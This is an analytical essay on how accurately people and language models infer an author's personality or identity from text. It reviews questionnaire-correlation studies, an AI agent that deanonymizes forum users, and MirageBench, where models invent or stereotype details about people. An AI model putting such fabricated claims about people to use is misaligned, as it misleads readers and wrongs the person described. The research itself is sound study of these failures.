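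Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, tested whether confidence becomes more trustworthy as people learn more about each other. They studied dating couples who had been together for 3 weeks to 6 years. One partner filled in questionnaires on sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. The other tried to predict the answers and said how confident they were.

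Average confidence was around 80 per cent on all four questionnaires. On the 37 questions about activities, people thought they had matched their partner's answer exactly 21.8 times on average, and had actually done so 10.8 times. An exact match on a rating scale is a strict test, but people had that test in mind when they estimated their score. More confident people were more accurate about self-esteem, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlations for the other three questionnaires were 0.17, 0.16 and −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of about fifty couples.

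A second study followed 40 college roommates who did not know each other before the semester. After six weeks, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 63 to 70 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the four questionnaires and fell slightly on the fourth. The overall change was too small to rule out chance, though a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest improvement. But the predictions got significantly worse at distinguishing one roommate from another on two questionnaires, and better on one.

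Swann and Gill think confidence comes from the *richness* of an impression, meaning how much information it contains and how well that information fits together. In a third study, 55 people described their dating partner for five minutes. Those who gave fuller, better integrated descriptions and answered questions about their partner faster were also more confident. But irrelevant information enriches an impression as much as relevant information does. Someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may become surer that the partner has had few lovers, because all three seem to fit a moral person.

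A reader of Doyle's forty posts is in a similar position. By the last one, the reader knows about the contractor, the budget and the German manual, and vividly pictures a steady, methodical woman. Most of those details have no bearing on whether she is patient at home. Swann and Gill tested predictions about people across many settings, but they suspect that people can more easily predict how someone will behave around them. By the same reasoning, a regular reader might predict Doyle's next blog post quite well and still know little else about her.

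Much apparent knowledge of an individual is knowledge of people in general. Swann and Gill tested this by comparing each set of predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen person of the same sex as the partner. For the real partner, the average correlation between predictions and answers ranged from 0.51 to 0.59 across the four questionnaires. For the random person, it was 0.24 to 0.28 on three of them and 0.49 on self-esteem. So even on self-esteem, the only subject where confidence indicated accuracy, people's predictions matched their partner little better than they matched a random person.

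Jeremy Biesanz and colleagues found something similar in first impressions, as Medical Xpress (2011) reports. People who ascribed a more typical personality to a new acquaintance felt more accurate, and they were, because most people have fairly typical personalities. But those who were highly confident were no more accurate than those who were moderately confident. This kind of accuracy is real, but it doesn't require knowing anything about the individual. A description such as "friendly, and prefers to avoid quarrels" will fit most people, so its success is no evidence that the reader learned anything from the posts. Back's correlations exclude this kind of accuracy because they depend on telling one page owner from another.

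### Opinions written to order

Readers can also misjudge a writer by ignoring why a text was written. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly from another student's politics exam. The essay either defended or attacked Castro. Some readers learned that the writer could choose a side, while others saw an exam question that told the writer which side to take. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

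| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

If every student would obey the instructor, the essay is equally likely whatever the writer believes. By Bayes' rule, readers should then keep their estimate at the base rate, and the two figures in the second row should be the same. They differ by 21 points, half the difference in the first row, so readers took the instruction into account, but far too little.

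Jones and Harris ran two more experiments to address several innocent explanations, including the possibility that readers had missed the instruction. In the second experiment, with 97 students, the text was an opening statement for a debate, and the readers clearly understood the arrangement. When the captain or adviser had picked a pro-Castro side, they rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They still rated the assigned supporter's attitude toward Castro at 41 and the assigned opponent's at 24. Having some readers first write an assigned speech themselves made no systematic difference.

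Perhaps readers instead inferred the writer's view from the writer's skill at finding arguments. In the third experiment, 121 students heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, by a speaker with either a northern or a southern accent. They also heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. On a scale from 15 to 105, where higher meant more opposed to segregation, listeners put the northerner who had to argue for segregation at 60 and the one who had to argue against it at 90. For the southerner, the figures were 48 and 73. In all three experiments, taking away the choice of side removed only about half of the text's effect on judgments.

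Some effect is reasonable, because the speakers still chose their own words and could have refused. Suppose that 20 per cent of students support Castro, and that a supporter would write a defence this convincing with probability 0.8 and an opponent with probability 0.5. The essay then raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 20 to 29 per cent. Jones and Harris accept that their speakers had some of this freedom, but conclude that readers infer more from such a text than is rational. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have replicated the effect for over thirty years and with other attitudes, although mostly with American students.

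The average also hides how much readers disagreed about the student whom the instructor had told to defend Castro. Their estimates varied far more for this student than for any other writer. Some discounted the essay almost entirely, while others treated it as close to the writer's real view. Press officers' blog posts, lawyers' briefs and sponsored reviews are also written to order, and knowing who ordered them is evidently not enough to make every reader discount them.

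### Forgetting what is missing

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied the same weakness using a number task with a definite right answer. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If someone guessed "above", the computer then showed all the remaining numbers over 100 and hid the rest, unless some were required to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

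In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

In a control group of 38 people, the computer filled each gap with a 70 or a 130, as appropriate, and the average answer was 110. The 74 people who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves answered 119 on average. Few of them consistently made a partial correction. About half of the participants in this and two similar versions were consistent enough to classify, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or averaged only the numbers they could see. Feedback on six earlier rounds did not help.

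Enke removed the selection to test whether people were unable to correct for it or forgot that anything was missing. In this version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random. Participants should then have counted each hidden number as 100, the average of the whole set the numbers were drawn from, which moves the estimate halfway from the visible average back to 100. This requires no reasoning about selection, but many participants again averaged only the numbers they saw.

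For a person, the equivalent of 100 is the base rate. Even if Doyle's posts were a random sample of her working life, a reader who wants to know what she is like in general would have to guess about the rest of her life. Her behaviour at home is surely more similar to her behaviour at work than one random number is to another, so the reader should adjust towards the base rate less than in the experiment. But they should still adjust somewhat, and a reader who forgets about the unseen parts of her life won't adjust at all.

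Two further results support the idea that people forget the hidden numbers. When Enke made the visible numbers more awkward to add up, without making the hidden ones harder to work out, participants neglected the hidden numbers more. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Participants could act on the reminder because they knew exactly how the computer chose what to hide. Doyle's readers don't know how she chooses what to post, so a reminder alone would probably help them less.

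## How well language models' judgments of authors match known facts

A language model reads all of Doyle's posts, including the comments a human reader would skip, so it should miss fewer cues. Researchers test whether this makes its judgments accurate by comparing them with something they already know about the author, usually the author's answers to a personality questionnaire.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, ran an early test of this kind. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked the models, which had not been trained for the task, to score each user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. The models' scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 across the traits. This is about as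 accurate as the averaged ratings of Back's nine or ten human observers. More updates improved accuracy, but a good part of it came from the first 20.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether repeated judgments agree with one another, and *validity* is whether they agree with the truth. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) measured both. The 1,214 participants were Italian Facebook users, most of them aged 18 to 25, who had shared two years of posts and filled in a ten-item questionnaire. The researchers gave each year of posts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with short definitions of the personality traits. They ran every request ten times, with no memory of earlier answers.

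| Trait | Agreement between single runs, Gemini | Agreement between single runs, GPT-4o | Gemini and GPT-4o | Models and self-report | Same, corrected for questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
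| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The first two columns cover the more recent year of posts, and the others combine both years. Once the researchers averaged ten runs, the reliability of both models' scores was about 0.95 or higher for every trait.

The last column corrects for the imprecision of the questionnaire, which had only two items per trait. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability for that trait. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.23 and the reliability was 0.70, so the corrected correlation is 0.23 ÷ √0.70, or about 0.27. Even the corrected correlations range only from 0.18 to 0.31.

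The models gave nearly the same answer every time, but the answer had little to do with how the users described themselves. All ten runs read the same posts, so if those posts make someone look more outgoing than he is, they skew every run in the same direction. Asking a model ten times whether Doyle is patient would even out the small random differences between its answers, but every answer would still rest on the same forty posts from a work blog.

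The table suggests that signals relevant to personality explain only a small part of the agreement between two different models, though Marengo and colleagues take that agreement as a sign that both models pick up such signals. Averaged over both years, extraversion scores from Gemini and GPT-4o correlate with self-reported extraversion at 0.25 and 0.26 respectively, after correction. If the two sets of scores had only the trait in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.25 × 0.26, or about 0.07, but they correlate at 0.83. Nearly all of the agreement must therefore come from something else in the posts that both models read in the same way, such as a cheerful tone or a lot of party photographs. Two models trained on much the same internet text may well make the same mistakes about what such things mean.

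A system would be badly overconfident about people if it measured its confidence by how often its own runs agree, or by asking a second model. For Doyle's profile, it would be accurate to write "Ten separate analyses found her patient," but that would give the reader almost no reason to believe she is patient.

### Answers to a question

These two studies used only writing that had already been filtered, so the models saw just part of what people write. Researchers can avoid most of this filtering by asking people to talk, and the results are often better.

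In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score transcripts of people's speech. Some people had said aloud whatever came into their heads, and others had recorded short daily video diaries. The models got instructions but no worked examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. Their scores matched people's self-ratings at least as closely as established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. The average of all seven models' scores matched best.

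*Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release, reports that in a study of more than 160 people, the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings by friends or family did. It adds that the study did not test the models against friends or family, so the comparison relies on figures from other research on other people. At least one experiment has made the comparison directly, with an older model and a different kind of text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, in which Derner and others had 155 Czech participants write four short letters, such as a complaint and an apology. The participants' partners and two outside raters consistently judged them better than GPT-4 did.

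Part of the Michigan team later used the diaries to assess psychological problems. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to spend about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six models then rated each diary for signs of psychological problems, from anxiety to reckless behaviour. Averaged over the whole period, their ratings correlated with people's own daily ratings at 0.42. The models had about 15 diaries of 120 words per person, or 1,800 words, roughly half of what Peters and Matz's models read. One reason for caution is that people rated themselves on the same days they recorded the diaries, so a model only had to judge how someone was during those two or three weeks, which is easier than judging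 what someone is like in general.

Conversation seems to help too. Di Cursi and colleagues also describe an experiment with 600 Americans in which GPT-4's trait scores correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 when the chatbot's task had been to assess the user's personality. The scores were least accurate when it had acted as an ordinary assistant. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for conversations meant to assess personality, in which the model can ask a follow-up question when an answer is ambiguous.

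A model might learn more about a person from a few minutes of answers than from two years of posts, for several reasons. Everyone answers the same question, so differences between answers come from the people rather than from their choice of topic. Omissions also become informative, like the empty licence box on a job application. If Doyle has to say each day who was there on the most significant occasion, and she answers "nobody" for two weeks, a model can learn something from that. The audience is a researcher rather than an employer or four hundred acquaintances, and people revise speech less than writing. Ringwald and colleagues add that an open question leads people to talk about whatever matters most to them, which is also a selection effect, but one that favours relevant material.

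A model that gets Doyle's posts from a stranger has none of this. The better correlations indicate what a model might learn by interviewing her, and they should not be used to justify confidence in a profile based on her blog.

Asking people questions does not guarantee a good result either. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of interviews with 518 adults, averaging almost 3,000 words. When they simply asked GPT-5 mini to score the transcripts, the highest correlation between its scores and self-reports was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and the correlation for extraversion was −0.09. Telling the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

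*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same interviews by Zhu, Li and colleagues, includes a participant who described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. The model treated the busy week as a permanent trait and rated this person's extraversion 4.5 out of 5, while the questionnaire score was 2.0. The interviews concerned stressful or unusual circumstances, such as a firefighter's most frightening call, and Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why prompting did worse than in Wright's study, where people could talk about anything. They also used one small model at a time, whereas Wright and colleagues averaged seven.

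Results changed after *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same settings, using 80 per cent of the interviews and the speakers' questionnaire scores, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent, about 104 people. Correlations were 0.69 and 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 both times for agreeableness, and 0.42 and 0.40 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion varied from 0.39 to 0.17 between the two runs, and the one for openness stayed slightly below zero.

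The correlation of 0.72 is far higher than any other in this literature for a model that reads text, but it may not show that the model can judge individuals. The interviews came from five groups: firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. Each group answered different questions, so a model can easily tell from a transcript which group the speaker belongs to. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by learning those averages and nothing about the individual. That would be like borrowing claims about Doyle from her occupation. A simpler method in the same study predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (0.58) than after training on all 414 (0.48), which fits this explanation because a model should need fewer examples to recognize a firefighter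 than a conscientious person. Zhu and colleagues suggest a different cause, a setting that they did not tune. Correlations within each group would settle the question, but the published figures pool all five.

Fine-tuning teaches a model how language relates to questionnaire scores in a particular set of people. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that fine-tuned models did better than models that were only prompted on written answers to open questions. When researchers trained models to predict how people would rate the answers themselves, the predicted and actual ratings had an average correlation of 0.83. Models can evidently learn to describe a text very well, but it is harder to infer what its author is like.

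### The no-text baseline

Most people score near the average on most personality traits, so a model can often come close to a person's scores by guessing the average, without reading anything the person wrote. If a model reads Doyle's posts, fills in a personality questionnaire as it thinks she would, and comes within half a point of her real scores on a scale from 1 to 5, it may have done no better than it would have without the posts.

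In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 and three smaller open models on 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts. Each model read a user's posts and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers then gave the models the same questionnaire without any posts. This *no-text baseline* shows what a model answers by default, so only an improvement on it can count as evidence that the model took something from the posts. The researchers also compared the models with random draws from the scores of a large population.

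For openness, the small model Gemma was off by an average of 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them, so by this measure the posts didn't help. A random draw was off by 0.68. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 without posts to 0.50 with them. The largest gain was Llama's on agreeableness, where the posts reduced the error from 1.33 to 0.68 when the model answered the whole questionnaire at once. But Gemma's error in the same format was 0.57 without any posts, so the posts may only have moved Llama from a strange default to a sensible one.

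Di Cursi and colleagues then split GPT-4's error on openness by how open the users really were. The error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so describing everyone as quite open gives a low average error. But it gives larger errors for unusual people, for whom an individual profile would be most useful.

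Comparing a model with random guesses can make a poor judge look good. Marengo and colleagues compared their models with guesses spread evenly over the whole questionnaire scale. On openness, the combined models had 72 per cent less squared error than those guesses, although the models' scores correlated with the users' own at just 0.20. Giving every user the same middling score would also have produced much less error than the random guesses.

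Average error also barely falls when a model has a small amount of real knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve and a model makes the best possible use of a correlation r, its average error is √(1 − r²) times the error from giving everyone the average score. For r = 0.3 that is 0.95, a reduction of only 5 per cent. A model can therefore rank people slightly better than chance and still produce errors that look the same as those of a model that read nothing, so Di Cursi's results don't contradict those of Peters and Matz, who drew on the same collection of Facebook data. Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, so it is unclear how well their models ranked the 125 users.

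They also gave the models the posts in growing portions, using the six longest collections for GPT-4. As the text grew, the error fell in some cases, stayed flat in others, and sometimes rose for neuroticism. Peters and Matz, with many more users, found that more updates helped, though the benefit levelled off. We would expect both results if additional posts mostly repeat the same selection.

All three studies of Facebook posts used older models, and today's much stronger ones may well interpret posts better. A developer can easily repeat the no-text test to see how much a new model draws from someone's writing. For Doyle, the developer would ask the model to describe a county bridge inspector who keeps a blog, then compare that description with the profile based on her posts. Details that appear in both probably didn't come from her posts.

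### What a correlation means for one person

To judge a profile of one person, readers need to know what a correlation across a group implies for an individual. Suppose a model scores many authors' posts for extraversion, and one author's score is two standard deviations above average, which puts him in about the top 2 per cent. How likely is he to be an extravert?

If both the text scores and the real trait follow bell curves, two short formulas give the answer, measured in standard deviations from the average:

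Best estimate of his trait = r × 2
Spread around that estimate = √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.3, the best estimate is 0.6 and the spread is 0.95. The average person, at 0, is 0.6 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63 spreads below the estimate, and about 26 per cent of a bell curve falls below that point. With a correlation of 0.7, the estimate is 1.4, the spread is 0.71, and about 2.5 per cent of the curve falls below the average.

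| For an author whose text score is in the top 2% | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the trait, in standard deviations above average | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance that he is below average on the trait | 26% | 2.5% |
| Chance that he really is in the top 2% | 7% | 20% |

The first correlation is typical of models that read Facebook posts, and the second, 0.7, is the best that fine-tuning achieved on interviews. At the first correlation, a model that calls this author "more outgoing than average" will be wrong about one time in four, so it should add "probably". If it calls him "extremely outgoing" and readers take that to mean the top 2 per cent, it will be wrong 93 per cent of the time, and even at 0.7 it would be wrong in four cases out of five. The author is most likely only somewhat outgoing, even if his posts are extremely so, because his extreme score is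 partly due to chance, his choice of posts, or the platform.

Very few authors have scores this extreme. Someone only one standard deviation above average has a 38 per cent chance of being below average on the trait at a correlation of 0.3, and a 16 per cent chance at 0.7. A profile that lists all five traits will consist mostly of such cases, and at a correlation of 0.3 many of them are best left out.

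These figures also may not apply to an author who differs from the people in the study. The correlation for young Italians' Facebook posts is weak evidence about the correlation for engineers' blogs, which could easily be lower.

### Self-reports as a yardstick

Every correlation so far measures agreement with what people say about themselves. People can be wrong about themselves, so when a model disagrees with a questionnaire, the model could be right.

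Some of the disagreement is measurement error. The questionnaire in the interview studies, like Marengo's, had two items per trait, and its reliability ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for error of this size raises a correlation by a fifth to a half, so a correlation of 0.2 would become 0.3 at most.

The correction removes only random error, so it doesn't account for people who consistently think too well of themselves. Marengo's models rated users as much less agreeable and conscientious than the users rated themselves. Either the models rated them too low, or people look worse on Facebook than they are, or the users flattered themselves on the questionnaire. In the interviews, the models erred in the other direction, giving far too many high scores for the same two traits. Adjusting a model to fit one of these collections would make it less accurate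 on the other.

Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. The friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.30 on average, and with GPT-4's scores at 0.28. For conscientiousness, the models' scores and the friends' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than either did with self-reports. Both may reflect something the users did not see in themselves. But the friends had read the same kind of posts as the models, so their ratings and the models' scores may share the same error. With 68 people, the difference could also be chance.

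Authors' behaviour would be the best check on these judgments, and there is a little evidence about it. Wright and colleagues report that the models' scores also predicted daily behaviours and mental health outcomes. This makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to imitate how people describe themselves, though the result comes from diaries and spoken thoughts, not public posts.

Asking the subjects whether a profile is accurate is a much weaker check. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants rated the chatbot's assessment and the questionnaire equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Yet the two methods gave significantly different scores for extraversion and agreeableness, so at least one must have been inaccurate for those traits.

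Questionnaires can also test a model's own confidence, though only one study covered here tried this. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani had GPT-4 rate its confidence in each trait score between 0 and 1. According to Di Cursi and colleagues' 2025 review, these ratings were unreliable, and asking for them made the trait scores less accurate.

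### Guesses that are simply right or wrong

Who wrote a text is a matter of fact, so the standard for judging a model's answer is not in dispute. Studies of authorship identification raise privacy concerns, but they also offer a rare chance to check a model's claims about people, and its decisions to make no claim, against known facts.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), an AI agent tried to name the people behind 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed directly identifying details. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86, which leaves one person unaccounted for in the published counts. Its *precision*, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90 per cent, and it identified 67 per cent of the people. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, precision was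 between 72 and 90 per cent, and the agent identified between 25 and 52 per cent of the people.

Abstention accounts for much of the difference between 67 and 90 per cent. The agent gave no name in a quarter of the cases. If it had guessed in those cases and always been wrong, only 67 per cent of its names would have been right. Abstaining is better for the reader, because a wrong name can attribute one person's words to another.

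The 90 per cent figure comes from an unusual group, however. To check the agent's answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose people who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. These people aren't trying to stay anonymous and have probably been open about other things too. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the agent to identify fewer people outside this group, but they argue that it should not make wrong guesses more often, because a well-calibrated system would abstain when the evidence is weak.

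Even if they are right, precision would fall among more guarded writers. The agent named 67 people in every 100 correctly and about 7 incorrectly. If it still named 7 guarded writers in every 100 incorrectly but only 20 correctly, 74 per cent of its names would be right. If it named only 10 correctly, precision would be 59 per cent. Its names for guarded people would therefore deserve much less trust than its names for open ones, and a reader who sees only the name can't tell which case applies.

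Lermen's team had a milder version of the checking problem when they tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists whose identities they did not know. The agent gave names for 11 and abstained or refused on the rest. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had to check by hand and say they cannot be certain of the true rate.

Trait studies have the same bias, though it is less obvious. Peters and Matz could study only people who took a personality test on Facebook and donated their posts to science, so we know least about how well models judge people who would never do this.

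Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested confidence more directly. Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and the researchers wanted to know whether a title and abstract are enough to identify the author. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, five possible authors from the same field, including the real one, and asked how likely each was to have written the paper. The model's first choice was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for twenty graduate researchers who judged five papers each.

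Picking a name at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. The model did about twice as well, which is a real result for so little text. Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement, but they are comparing the model with human participants, who did worse than chance and so make a poor benchmark.

The researchers measured confidence by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of guesses with similar stated confidence. The humans' error was 0.37 and the model's was 0.30. The human figure looks more like a sign of overconfidence, since the participants' average confidence was 49 per cent and they were right 11 per cent of the time, though Gloire and Mitra see it as a sign of uncertainty. The model's error is smaller but still large, with its stated confidence off by 30 percentage points on average.

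The paper also gives lower calibration errors of 0.06 and 0.08 for seemingly similar tasks, possibly because those figures count the model's confidence in all five candidates instead of only its first choice. That makes it hard to say exactly how well calibrated the model was. Still, its confidence became less trustworthy as the candidates became harder to tell apart. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.08 with a method of choosing rival candidates that found people whose work was more like the real author's.

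Further deliberation did not help. When one model reconsidered another's answers over several rounds, it spread its confidence over more candidates and left the real author off its shortlist more often. The abstract contained no further evidence. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the real author was always among the five candidates.

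## Controlled experiments on unsupported claims about people

Studies of real authors can show that a model was wrong about someone, but they seldom show whether it had grounds for its claim. Researchers can test this by inventing a person, choosing which facts a model sees, and comparing each of its claims with those facts. Sun and colleagues, who devised the four kinds of claim applied to Karen Doyle, published such a test, MirageBench, in August 2026.

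### Three facts and six tasks

MirageBench contains 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet, living situation and taste in music, but the models receive only three facts, worded as remarks the person has made to an AI assistant. Alex Chen, for example, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

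The models then performed six tasks for each person. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a birthday gift for $100, described the person's home, and named what stresses the person most. They had a general instruction to be "specific and personalized".

The experiment tested twelve models, and a thirteenth, Claude Opus 4.7, judged their responses. It split them into 143,616 claims, about 13 per response, and sorted the claims into the four kinds: stated, inferred in one short step, borrowed from a group, or invented. The judge had both the three facts and the full profile, but used the profile only to mark separately whether each claim was true.

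To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims, 100 of each kind, without seeing the judge's labels. The human and the judge agreed on the kind of claim in 90 per cent of cases, and on whether it was over-inference in 95 per cent. The human found over-inference in 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had passed as short inferences, and accepted 6 of the 200 that the judge had labelled as borrowed or invented. If those proportions hold for all the claims, the human would have found over-inference in about 46 per cent of them, compared with the judge's 42 per cent.

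### How much the models added

Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35 per cent of its claims (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49 per cent (Qwen3-8B). On average, 26 per cent of claims restated a fact, about a third were short inferences, 10.5 per cent were borrowed from stereotypes and 31 per cent were invented. Removing every stereotyped claim would therefore still leave about three quarters of the over-inference. Newer models have improved modestly, from a rate of 45 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to 38.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, a flagship model from 2026.

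The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Stated | Short inference | Borrowed | Invented | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| Main source of stress | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
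| Birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

The best model at describing homes over-inferred in 52.5 per cent of its claims, compared with 34 per cent for the worst model at choosing gifts. A model can base a gift on a hobby the person has mentioned, for example by choosing a chalk bag for a climber. The three facts about Alex don't mention a home, so models made up details such as a modern, functional apartment for the engineer, or warm lighting and a few plants. Readers expect letters of recommendation to praise specific achievements, so models made those up too, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

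The 150 people fall into three groups of 50: those who fit the stereotype of their occupation, those who defy it, and those who do neither. Models over-inferred in 44.8 per cent of claims about people who fit the stereotype, 43.9 per cent for the neutral group, and 37.0 per cent for people who defy it. All twelve models showed a gap between people who fit the stereotype and people who defy it. The models never saw the full profiles, so the three facts most likely explain the gap. Derek Park, who teaches kindergarten, mentions a pupil who learned to tie his shoes, a scarf he knitted for his girlfriend, and a 500-pound deadlift. Facts like these may disrupt the stereotype of a kindergarten teacher, or they may just give a model more to write about. Doyle's posts about rust and bolts fit the stereotype of an engineer very well, so a model would have little reason to abandon it.

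### How far to trust the rate

The user had asked for some of the over-inference. In the prompts about the home and about stress, the user asks what the model *thinks*, which invites a guess, and those two tasks account for 43 per cent of the over-inference in the study. In the prompt for the letter, the user tells the model to "Make it convincing." Without these three tasks, the rate is still 32 per cent.

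Even that figure is somewhat too high, because the judge also counted claims that the request itself implies. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the response assumed that the user was planning a weekend trip, the judge labelled the assumption as invented. Sun and colleagues defend this labelling by arguing that a deployed system has no special access to what users intend, though they accept that it makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks. Their argument is weak, since someone who asks for an itinerary has revealed an interest in a trip. But claims implied by the request can hardly explain most of the unsupported claims in a gift recommendation.

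The rate is harder to apply to Doyle. A model can restate far more from forty posts than from three remarks, so the share of unsupported claims in her profile would probably be lower, though their number might not be. None of the six tasks is a character sketch. The closest is the question about stress, which had a rate of 40 per cent. The people are also synthetic, and a language model wrote about half of them, so they may be tidier than real people. The person described in MirageBench is also the reader, so Alex would notice at once if the model described the wrong apartment. Someone reading about Doyle couldn't check her profile that way.

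There is also only one judge, and it comes from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. The human check doesn't rule out a bias towards that family, because the published agreement figures pool all the models. Any such bias would affect every task alike, so comparisons between tasks are safer than comparisons between models.

### Listing inferences instead of writing

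Sun and colleagues also showed the models the same three facts and asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer, noting whether each item was stated or inferred and briefly explaining it. The judge rated 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of these claims "incorrect", depending on the model. On average, that is 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate on the writing tasks. The researchers conclude that models can identify certain inferences as unwarranted when asked, but otherwise make them anyway.

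However, the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the paper never defines "incorrect". It could mean borrowed or invented, as in the writing tasks, but the judge also had a separate "incorrect" label for claims that are false according to the full profile. Suppose a model lists 20 claims about Alex. Four have no support, and only one of those four contradicts the profile. Then 5 per cent of the list is incorrect in the second sense, while 20 per cent is over-inference.

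The requests differ in other ways too. A list can include the three facts themselves, which lowers the error rate, and a model that makes a list doesn't have to mention the person's home. So we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking for evidence and how much from letting the model choose its topics. It would be fairer to ask for a list of what the facts imply about the home, then apply the same four labels to it.

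Some of the gap is probably real, because other experiments also find that models can recognize good evidence without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often. They asked, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which account to accept. Then they swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on which account it accepted. GPT-6 Sol identified the source every time and always changed its choice accordingly. In two models that had largely ignored the swap, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the swap's effect by 39 and 47 percentage points.

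This suggests that a system profiling Doyle should first list claims with the posts that support them, then write only from that list. But Sun and colleagues did not test any remedies, so it is unknown whether the system would invent claims again when writing the profile.

### Models that audit themselves

After each writing task, the model listed the claims in its own response and sorted them into the four kinds. If models did this well, developers would not need an outside judge.

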